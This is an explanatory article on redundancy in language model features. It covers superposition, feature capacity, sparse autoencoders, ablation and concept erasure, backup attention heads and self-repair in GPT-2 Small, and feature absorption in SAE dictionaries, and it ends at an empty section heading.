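# Redundant Capacity in Language Model Features, and How Chosen Features Can Be Created or Tuned

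## Features, shared capacity and duplicate copies

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. To predict well, it has to track many properties of the text, such as the language, the topic, or whether a line of code contains a mistake. Researchers call such a property a feature when the model represents it internally. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by examining their inner workings, began with the problem of finding features. Some researchers in the field now try to change features one at a time, for instance to remove a piece of knowledge, weaken a tendency, or build a new feature in a place the engineer chooses.

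The way models store features makes this harder. A model has more features than it has separate room for, so many of them share space, and the same feature is often available in more than one place. People use "redundancy" to mean shared space, duplicate features, or unused space, and an engineer who mistakes one for another will get unexpected results from an edit.

### The residual stream and its directions

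Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream, and this view of the architecture goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The stream is the main channel between layers, so whatever an early layer computes has to travel through it to reach later ones. *Talking Heads* found that layers in two language models write features into small subspaces of the stream, and later layers read them from there. One such subspace in GPT-2 has only three dimensions.

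Most later work assumes the picture of features set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Each feature has a direction in the space of activations, the numbers a model computes while it runs. If the "dog" feature has direction W₁ and strength x₁, and the "French" feature has direction W₂ and strength x₂, then a passage in French about a dog adds x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ to the activations. A later layer can recover the strength of "dog" by taking the dot product of the activations with W₁. This picture is a hypothesis with a good deal of evidence behind it, but it has exceptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists several, including days of the week and months, which in some models lie on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace.

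Nobody has a satisfactory definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. They wrote with the third in mind but did not commit to it.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition means using these overlapping directions to store more features than there are dimensions. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, a readout along an overlapping direction picks up some of it.

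Sharing dimensions does little harm when features are rare. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network with five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to represent them, and varied how often each feature occurred. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

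Shi and colleagues show why rarity matters with an even smaller example, which stores two on-or-off features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If only the first is on, h is 1, and if only the second is on, h is −1. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers f₁ from h and f₂ from −h. This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and h is 0, just as it is when both are off. If each is on independently in 5 percent of inputs, both are on in one input out of 400.

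Superposition is also the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. But a mixed neuron is weak evidence of superposition. Rotating two perpendicular features away from the neuron axes makes every neuron respond to both, although the features stay perfectly separate. Bricken and colleagues also found that neurons can be mixed in networks forced to have no superposition, because a neuron that covers two features ambiguously can lower the loss (the error that training minimises) more than a neuron that covers one cleanly. According to a claim from 2026, most neurons in language models do one main job.

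### Reading features out

The simplest tool for finding a feature is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict the feature from activations. Researchers collect texts with and without the feature, record the stream's activations, and fit a direction that separates the two groups. A probe needs a control because its own ability to fit data can be mistaken for structure in the model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes a common control, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels.

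Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information can be read, and the model may not use it. A poor probe score is also inconclusive. In the example of two features stored in one number, no linear probe can explain more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, but a ReLU reads both almost perfectly.

A probe finds a property that somebody thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for features without a list. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions taken from a long learned list, often called a dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their encoder turns an activation vector x into a strength for each dictionary feature i:

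fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector of weights and aᵢ a learned offset. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths, with dᵢ the direction of feature i and b another offset:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises every active feature, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from as few features as possible. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

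Bricken and colleagues used the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. Templeton and colleagues used dictionaries of up to about 34 million. Fewer than 300 of these features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65 percent of the features were never active on a sample of ten million tokens.

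A dictionary feature is an estimate that may not match anything the model uses, and one concept can appear as several entries. Shi and colleagues also report that, on several standard evaluations, SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones. Templeton and colleagues said that their dictionary was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check how faithfully it captured the model's computation.

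### Changing features

Ablation removes something in order to see what the model does without it. The target may be a whole component, whose output the researcher replaces with zero or an average, or it may be a single direction. To ablate a direction v̂ of length one, the researcher replaces the stream h with

h − (h · v̂) v̂

and nothing downstream can then read any signal along v̂. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives a clean example. The experimenters fitted a direction to a tendency to derail on a test item and projected it out at all 80 layers of the model. Derailed responses fell from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 in one split of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction of the same length left the counts at 19 and 23, so it mattered which direction was missing.

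Steering also acts while the model runs, but it changes how strongly a feature is present, usually by adding a multiple of its direction to the stream or by holding a dictionary feature at a set value. The weights, the learned numbers that define the model, don't change, and the effect ends when the steering does. Templeton and colleagues could steer Claude 3 Sonnet in ways that fitted their interpretation of the features. A weight edit lasts because it replaces a weight matrix W with W + ΔW, where the engineer chooses ΔW to alter one behaviour, fact or feature. In all these cases, any unintended change is a side effect.

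### How much room a feature has

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, put a number on the room a feature has to itself. They call it the feature's capacity and define it as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the vector that represents feature i and the sum runs over all features, i included. The numerator measures the feature's own vector. The denominator adds the squared overlap with every other vector, so capacity falls as neighbours crowd in. It lies between 0 and 1, and a feature with no vector at all counts as 0.

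Two features at right angles in two dimensions, W₁ = (1, 0) and W₂ = (0, 1), have a dot product of 0, so each has capacity 1/(1 + 0) = 1 and the total is 2. If two features instead share one dimension as opposites, W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1, their dot product is −1. Its square is 1, so each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 and the total is 1. In both cases, the total capacity equals the number of dimensions.

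Three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other have pairwise dot products of −1/2. Each feature then has capacity 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, for a total of 2. Each of the five features in the toy network's pentagon has capacity 2/5, again for a total of 2. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions, but it can be lower. If two features in a plane have the same direction, each has capacity 1/2, for a total of 1, and the other dimension is unused.

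Elhage and colleagues had defined the same quantity and called it feature dimensionality. It describes only geometry. Shi and colleagues point out that it does not determine how accurately a later layer can read the feature, or whether any later layer reads it.

Scherlis and colleagues explain why training might give some features a whole dimension and others a fraction by treating capacity as a limited total to be divided among features. If more capacity for a feature never makes the loss worse, the best allocation uses the whole total. When a little more capacity for feature A would lower the loss by more than the same amount would for feature B, moving some from B to A improves the allocation. These moves stop when the marginal gains are equal, or when a feature reaches the maximum of 1 or the minimum of 0. Two features can therefore both have a fraction of a dimension only if their marginal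 gains are the same.

Whether features share capacity depends as much on how their gains change with added capacity as on the size of those gains. With diminishing returns, each addition helps a feature less than the one before, so the marginal gains of different features can be equal when each has fractional capacity, and the features share. If returns increase instead, giving all the capacity to one feature works better than sharing it.

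They could solve one model exactly. Its task is to compute a weighted sum of squared inputs, with each input counting as a feature and its weight vᵢ as its importance. Rarity enters through the kurtosis k, a measure of how much a feature's variation comes from occasional large values; a bell curve has k = 3, and making a feature rarer raises k. For k above 3 the best capacity is

Cᵢ = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

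cut off at 0 and 1, with λ chosen so that the capacities add up to the number of dimensions.

When three equally important features with kurtosis k = 5 share two dimensions, each gets a capacity of 2/3, as in the triangle. A feature has this kurtosis if it is zero on 64 percent of inputs and uniformly distributed around zero on the rest. If one feature is 1.2 times as important as the others, its capacity rises to 0.875 and theirs drop to about 0.56. At 4/3 times, it has a dimension to itself and the others get half a dimension each. If one feature is only half as important as the other two, it gets no capacity and they get a dimension each. When k is 3 or less, features are either fully represented or ignored.

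This result comes from toy models, in which the features are independent, the researchers know them in advance, and the network has a single small hidden layer. Details differ even between toy models. In the network of Elhage and colleagues, many features have a capacity near 1/2 and are arranged in opposed pairs, while the squaring model spreads capacity smoothly. The calculation also describes the best possible allocation, which training may not reach. Shi and colleagues discuss small networks with ample width in which random starting weights still put several features on the same neuron, and later training can leave them there. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Nobody has the full list of a language model's features, so nobody can compute the sum in the formula. The budget argument gives a reason to expect features to share capacity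 in such a model, especially rare features of middling importance, but it does not measure that sharing.

### Sharing, copies and slack

"Redundant capacity" can mean that several features share a dimension. Editing one of them then affects the others. In the triangle, ablating the direction of feature 1 while feature 2 is active removes feature 2's component of −1/2 along that direction, which lowers a readout of feature 2 from 1 to 3/4. Steering feature 1 up by one unit lowers the readouts of features 2 and 3 by 1/2 each. For the opposed pair in one dimension, deleting one feature also deletes the other.

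Overlaps in a real residual stream are mostly much smaller than this. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared ablating a concept's direction with ablating random directions, and measured how well the concept still separated. Ablating the concept's direction removed 66.3 percent of the separation on average, while ablating a random direction removed about 1/d of it, where d is the width of the stream. That fraction is tiny when d is in the thousands.

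Erasing a concept risks damaging others whose directions lie close to its own, and these tend to be related in meaning. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) cites earlier findings that erasure mainly disturbs a small neighbourhood of semantically related concepts. A possible remedy, from *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026), is to subtract from the directions marked for erasure whatever part the concepts worth keeping can account for, then erase only the remainder. This leaves the kept concepts unchanged, but it also preserves any part of the unwanted concept that lies in the space they span.

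Duplicate copies cause the opposite problem, where an edit fails because it leaves another copy in place. Suppose the stream holds the same value f in two coordinates, as (f, f), and the second coordinate is noisier. A probe will rely more on the cleaner first coordinate. Removing the direction it found leaves much of f in the second coordinate, where a new probe can find it. *Null It Out* (2020) reported this in practice. After it projected out one classifier's direction, new classifiers could often still recover the property with better than chance accuracy. Its method therefore trains a classifier, removes that classifier's direction, and repeats until no linear information about the property is left.

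*LEACE* (2023) showed that a shorter search is enough. A projection removes all linear information about a concept if and only if it makes the covariance between the activations and the concept zero. In the (f, f) example, this covariance points along (1, 1) whatever the noise, so deleting that one direction is enough. The result covers only linear readers of a single vector, so a nonlinear reader may still recover the feature, and a later layer may recompute it from other information.

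Later layers can write back a component that an earlier ablation removed, which is why *From Behavior to Mechanism* ablated its direction at all 80 layers instead of one. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) observed this in Ouro, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Removing a single concept direction in only the second loop left all 42 test answers unchanged, because the later loops recomputed the concept. This is recomputation rather than a stored copy, but the two look alike to someone editing the model.

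Whole residual streams can also back each other up. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) studied a model with several parallel residual streams, ablating them in pairs and then restoring one of the pair. Restoring either stream 0 or stream 2 undid much of the damage to the model's output, while in other pairs one stream undid more of the damage than the other. Researchers call it self-repair when the surviving components shift their contributions after an ablation and partly restore the behaviour.

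The third meaning is slack, space that the model hardly uses, where an edit can have almost no side effects. The clearest case is a weight matrix W that receives inputs from only part of its input space. If every input c that matters satisfies ΔW c = 0, then (W + ΔW) c = W c, so the edit changes nothing for those inputs, however large ΔW is. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* uses this to erase concepts. It confines the change to the null space of the concepts to be preserved, which is the set of directions in which those concepts have no component.

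The guarantee covers only the preserved inputs. A direction that looks unused on a sample of text may carry a feature that appears once in a million tokens, and superposition is especially good at storing rare features. The toy models also give no reason to expect unused capacity, since their best allocation uses every dimension, so any unused capacity in a trained language model has to be shown by measurement.

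An ablation that changes nothing is ambiguous, because the ablated space could be unused or could hold one of several copies of the same information. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to remove more at once, across more directions or more layers, and compare the effect with that of removing random directions. In Ouro, deleting one concept direction in the second loop left all 42 answers intact, while deleting a ten-dimensional subspace at the same point left only 6.

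## Attention heads and neurons that compensate when another is removed

An ablation can also have little effect because later components change their output and preserve the behaviour, which is called self-repair. For several years, the usual explanation was that models contain backups that switch on when needed. An October 2026 account holds instead that the supposed backups oppose the component while it is present and stop when it is removed. An engineer who wants to delete a feature needs to know which account is right, because a backup may hold another copy of the feature, which an opposing component doesn't necessarily do.

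### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

A transformer has attention layers and MLP layers. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Researchers say that a head "attends" to the tokens it gives more weight. MLP layers consist of neurons and process each token's vector separately. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each.

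In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

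Three heads, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, do the last step. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend mostly to "Mary" and write that name into the residual stream, which raises its logit. Earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice and turn the name movers' attention away from it. Two more heads, the negative name movers, attend to the same name as the name movers but write in the opposite direction, which lowers its logit. The researchers speculated that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong.

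To check whether they had missed any copies, they then ablated all the name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. When they repeated their search in the ablated model, they found other heads that now raised the right name's logit directly. They called the eight strongest backup name movers.

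Before the ablation, four of the eight backup heads behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two mainly copied the subject, "John". Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors models that still work when parts are missing.

### The Hydra effect and two partial explanations

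Dropout is not necessary for this compensation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their prompts asked for facts, such as the sport Honus Wagner played.

Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer by replacing its output with its output from another prompt (a resample ablation). For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

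Later layers partly compensated for the ablated ones. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads of layer 18, and the attention heads of layer 20 then contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLP layers that normally push down the top answer's logit also did so less after the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads in several model families, on general text. They defined

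self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is gone and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied a great deal between tokens. Sometimes the correct token's logit even rose.

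Part of the compensation comes from normalisation. Before a model converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, but warned that the figure is rough.

Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that normally erase some of what an earlier component wrote. Suppose a head adds x to a token's logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output adds −0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. It looks as if other components made up 70 percent of the loss, but the neuron only stopped subtracting. In a typical case, a few neurons accounted for much of this effect, but the neurons involved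 differed between prompts.

They also proposed a reason for real backups. Several heads may be able to do the same job, with the earliest doing it and later ones acting only if it still needs doing. They reported that the backup name movers move names in ordinary text, and start to do so in the indirect-object task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, some common types of head did not seem to have backups. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

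### Treating an ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have one. They studied four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model read a statement and answered "True" or "False". Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. They measured the margin, which is the gap between the average logits of the right and wrong answer words.

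In each model, one or two neurons account for 53 to 57 percent of the whole model's effect on the margin. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. Instead of deleting the core, they moved its activation by controlled amounts. If the core's activation is a on a statement and a′ on its partner, the midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. They set the activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

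and call λ the dose. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value. At λ = 0 it is at the midpoint and favours neither answer, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's value and favours the wrong one. If the core's activation is 5 on a statement and 3 on the partner, then m = 4, Δ = −2 and a(λ) = 4 + λ.

At each dose they measured how much a later component contributes to the right answer. The component could be a neuron, one output channel of an attention head, or a direction computed from a layer's weights. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, where the core had received the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. This fall is the component's contribution, E. A positive E means that the component supports the right answer, and a negative E means that it opposes it. Their law is

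E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how strongly the component's contribution depends on the core, and own is what the component contributes when the core favours neither answer. Components with negative γ are counterweights, whose contribution falls as the core's signal grows, and those with positive γ are relays, which pass the signal on.

A hypothetical counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the intact model (λ = 1), lowering the margin by 2. It contributes 1 at λ = 0 and 1 + 3 = 4 at λ = −1. Ablating the core by moving it to the midpoint (λ = 0) therefore raises the component's contribution by 3. The same formula holds at every dose, so no backup has switched on, though the rise could be mistaken for one taking over. Two thirds of the rise, from −2 to 0, occurs because the component stops opposing the right answer. Only the last third supports the right answer,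 and it must come from information that reached the component by a route other than the core.

### Why one ablation cannot settle it

Measuring the component before and after the ablation does not always show whether it is a counterweight or a true spare part, which does nothing until the core's signal drops below some threshold. A counterweight with own = 3 and γ = −3 contributes 0 in the intact model and 3 at the midpoint, and a spare part could give the same two readings. The two differ only between those measurements. At λ = 1/2, the counterweight contributes 1.5, while a spare part with its threshold at λ = 1/4 still contributes nothing.

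Ordinary ablations also give researchers little control over the dose. Setting the core to a fixed value v amounts to a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

In the example with activations of 5 and 3, setting the core to zero is a dose of −4, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer much harder than the partner statement would. Setting it to an average of 4.5 is a dose of 1/2, so half of the signal remains. In the experiments, replacing the core with its dataset mean was neutral on average, but the dose reached 5.1 in absolute value for some pairs. Resample ablation from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on whether the sampled statement is true or false. This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda reported, although Ahmad and colleagues did not test it on general text.

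### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues chose the components to test using only the weights, keeping those whose output raises or lowers the logits of words related to truth or falsity, such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". Of these, 81 came late enough in their models to read the core's output, and 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The other 13 had slopes that were close to zero or too uncertain to count.

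Here, "followed the law" means that the slope was reliably different from zero, regardless of how straight the response was. To test whether the responses were linear, the researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran new experiments at 1/2 and −1/2. The fitted lines accounted for 65 to 91 percent of the variance in the new readings, depending on the model.

This shows that the response is smooth, but a curve fits it better than a line. A quadratic through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's error on the new doses, by the paper's own measure. The curvature is small and hardly changes the estimated slopes. A sharp threshold shared by all prompts would not produce this pattern. However, each reading averages hundreds of statement pairs, so the average could also slope gently if a component switched on at a different dose for each pair.

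When the dose is between −1 and 1, the core's activation lies between its two natural values for the pair. Outside this range, the responses level off and the line overshoots them. This restriction matters for the claim about earlier studies because many ordinary ablations give doses outside the range. For one name mover head in GPT-2 Small, replacing its output with the average gave a dose outside the range for 40 percent of sentence pairs.

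The paper features four counterweights, one per model. The Gemma counterweight is a neuron that raises the logits of words like "wrong". Summed over true and false statements, it lowered the margin by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by about 1.1 when the core had the partner's value. The Qwen neuron opposed the right answer by 5.7 in the intact model and still opposed it by about 1 when the core had the partner's value.

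All four have a negative own contribution, meaning that at the midpoint, with the core's information about the answer gone, they still work against the right answer. They are therefore probably not copies of the core's feature, although an ablation study that only recorded rising contributions would list them as compensating.

Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the change in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of 30 percent, because replacing the core's value with the partner's does not necessarily shrink the residual stream as a deletion does.

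The size of γ can be partly predicted from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions that each later component reads, and better-aligned components tended to have larger slopes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models). This suggests that the coupling exists before any intervention. But alignment does not predict the sign of γ, and it correlates with a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as with the slope.

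These results come from one task, with the answer read at a single token. The components were chosen for their truth-related vocabulary, and a different selection could change the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues also do not rule out true spares, which would depend very little on the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Such a component would be an exception to their law.

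### Back to the name movers

The same researchers tested the law on GPT-2 Small, using a task and heads that other people had already chosen. They treated two of the three name movers as the core and swapped the names in the sentence to get each partner. Ten heads from the published work on this task come late enough in the model to respond. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes: five backup heads, the third name mover and one negative name mover. The negative name mover had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

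Two of the other three heads were backups with slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The last, the second negative name mover, had a curved response that became almost straight when the researchers controlled the first negative name mover along with the core. The count of seven depends somewhat on the method, since all ten heads pass under a different convention for the replacement values.

Ahmad and colleagues take the negative slopes to mean that the reported backups were a release of opposition. The slopes alone don't establish this, because a head that gradually takes over a job as the name movers' signal weakens also has a negative γ. The law is evidence against a sudden switch, but it doesn't distinguish opposition from a gradual takeover. *Own* is more useful for that because it shows whether the head still supports the right answer without help from the core.

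Evidence from outside the law suggests that the GPT-2 backup heads can do the name movers' job, since they move names when given the name movers' input. They look more like overlapping capacity that the name movers normally suppress than like the truth neurons, which still oppose the right answer at the midpoint.

### Searching for backups by ablating twice

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned the original discovery of the backup heads into a general search. The researcher supplies a first set of components, S. The method ablates each other component u twice, once in the intact model and once in a model that already lacks S, and ranks the components by how much their effect grows:

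score(u) = size(z_S − z_{S+u}) − size(z_0 − z_u)

Here z is the model's logits, and the subscript shows which components have been removed, with 0 meaning none. The size is a weighted average of the squared changes, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. Subtracting the second term keeps components that were already important in the intact model from dominating the list.

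Gong and colleagues prove that the first ablation is necessary when a backup is perfectly dormant. Such a backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a component that never matters, so no score built from those measurements can separate them. The method also doesn't need to test every combination, because the change in u's effect already includes all its interactions with S. The computation required grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

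With the three name movers as the ablated set S, the method was tested on the other 141 heads of GPT-2 Small, eight of which are documented backups. It ranked a random backup above a random non-backup 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. Ablating 16 other sets of three heads, chosen for similar depth and similar damage when ablated, gave 40 percent, slightly worse than chance, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

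In these experiments, ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups as a group already contributed before the ablation, although Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant. Their contribution grew as more name movers were removed, which fits a graded response better than an all-or-nothing one.

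To test whether the response matters, the researchers ablated the name movers and held the documented backups at their usual outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. It fell by 0.90 when they held the top eight heads on the method's own list instead, and by 0.27 with eight random heads. This establishes that the change in these heads helps preserve the behaviour, but not that the heads are spares. Holding a head that normally opposes the behaviour at its usual output would also lower the logit difference, because its opposition would stay in place.

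The method scores each component by the change in its squared size, which can hide a large change in its contribution. Suppose the model had a single output number. If a component's contribution went from −2 to 1, its squared size would fall from 4 to 1, so it would score −3 and rank near the bottom, even though its contribution had risen by 3. A component that also rose by 3, but from 0, would score 9. The method is therefore better at finding components that start with little influence than at finding strong opposing ones. This suits a search for duplicates but misses much of what makes an ablation look harmless.

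Evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. Across twelve further tests on four kinds of mechanism, the score agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight models other than GPT-2, heads chosen using the score always filled in missing parts of a mechanism better than random heads did. They did better than the next most obvious heads of the same type in five of the eight.

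Someone who wants to delete a feature can start by ablating the suspected duplicate alone. If the behaviour gets stronger, the duplicate was opposing it, and the rise in the duplicate's contribution after the original is deleted comes at least partly from the end of that opposition. If nothing changes, the duplicate could be irrelevant, a spare, or a component whose support for the behaviour happens to cancel its opposition. Setting the original component to several strengths helps to separate these cases, and a positive contribution at the midpoint indicates that the information has another source. A new probe can also help find leftover copies. These tests cover only changes within the processing of a single token, not how a steered model corrects itself over several sentences.

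One extra round of ablation may not be enough. Wang and colleagues ablated the same heads from GPT-2 Small and from an isolated version of the mechanism they had found, which included the backup heads. Random choices of heads gave similar results in both, but a step-by-step search for the worst choice found sets of heads for which the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart. That gap is 87 percent of the intact model's logit difference, so the full model could still do much of the task in ways their list of heads did not cover.

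## One concept spread over several dictionary features

Unlike backup heads, which are part of the model, dictionary features are part of an SAE that a researcher trains separately. A search can therefore find four dictionary features for one concept even when the model stores that concept only once. Whether the model stores the concept once or several times, switching off one of the four features leaves some of the concept in place.

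### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues noticed that larger dictionaries tend to describe the same activations in finer detail, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a "math" feature in a small dictionary may split into "algebra" and "geometry" features in a larger one. This causes few problems for an engineer who expects it, because the pieces are usually easy to find and can be edited as a group.

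Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found the concept "starts with L" split between two features in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One feature responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and the other to tokens starting with an uppercase "L". To detect such splits automatically, they trained probes limited to k dictionary features. They scored each probe by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. If adding one more feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as part of a split. Going from one feature to two raised F1 sharply for "L" but hardly at all for "N".

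They also described a less visible problem, feature absorption, which arises when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S. Suppose the model stores "starts with S" along a direction s and "short" along a direction t, both of length one and perpendicular, so that the activation on "short" is s + t. A dictionary with one entry for s and one for t rebuilds this activation with both entries at strength 1. The sparsity penalty is the sum of each active entry's strength times its length, which here is 1 + 1 = 2. If the second entry is s + t instead, that entry alone rebuilds the activation at strength 1, and its length is √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the second, in which the "starts with S" entry is inactive on "short".

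Setting that entry to zero removes s from "sun" but has no effect on "short", where the entry was already zero. The model in this example has only one "starts with S" direction, and projecting out s would remove the feature from both words.

Chanin and colleagues checked the mechanism in a toy setting with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was active on 25 percent of inputs and each of the others on 5 percent. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four entries recovered all of them. They then made the second feature occur only with the first. The SAE's entry for the first feature stopped responding whenever the second was present, and the entry for the second came to combine both features' directions. The other two entries stayed correct.

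### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using a spelling task, because the right answer is known for every token. Their prompts gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the residual stream at that word and trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on 80 percent of the tokens, keeping the rest for evaluation. They then took SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for the same model, with about 16,000 or 65,000 dictionary features each, and picked the feature that best matched each probe.

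No SAE did as well as the probes. In dictionaries with few active features per token, the chosen features were usually right when they responded but missed many words. In dictionaries with many active features per token, they detected more words but also made more false detections.

In a layer 3 dictionary, feature 6510 responded to most tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not respond to "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction), about a fifth of the figure for 6510. But 1085 was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the stream.

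The researchers measured spelling by the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. Ablating feature 1085 on "short" lowered this difference far more than ablating any other dictionary feature. The drop might have come from some other part of 1085's direction, so they removed the component along the S probe and ablated the rest. This had no significant effect, which means the model was using the S component of 1085 to spell the word.

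An engineer who switched off feature 6510 to remove "starts with S" would miss "short" and any other word with its own absorbing feature. Researchers usually interpret a dictionary feature by looking mostly at the texts on which it is most active, so they would not see these gaps, which occur in other texts.

To estimate how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues examined words that the probe classified correctly but all the main dictionary features for the letter missed. They counted a case as absorption if the feature with the largest ablation effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and some they trained themselves on two other models. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features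 per token.

These rates are probably too low. The measure misses cases in which several features share the absorbed part or the main feature is only weakened. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention heads have copied the spelling information to a later token, so ablations at the original word have little effect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a looser measure that gives partial credit by adding up what other dictionary features contribute along the probe direction whenever the main ones fall short.

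### Different seeds, different dictionaries

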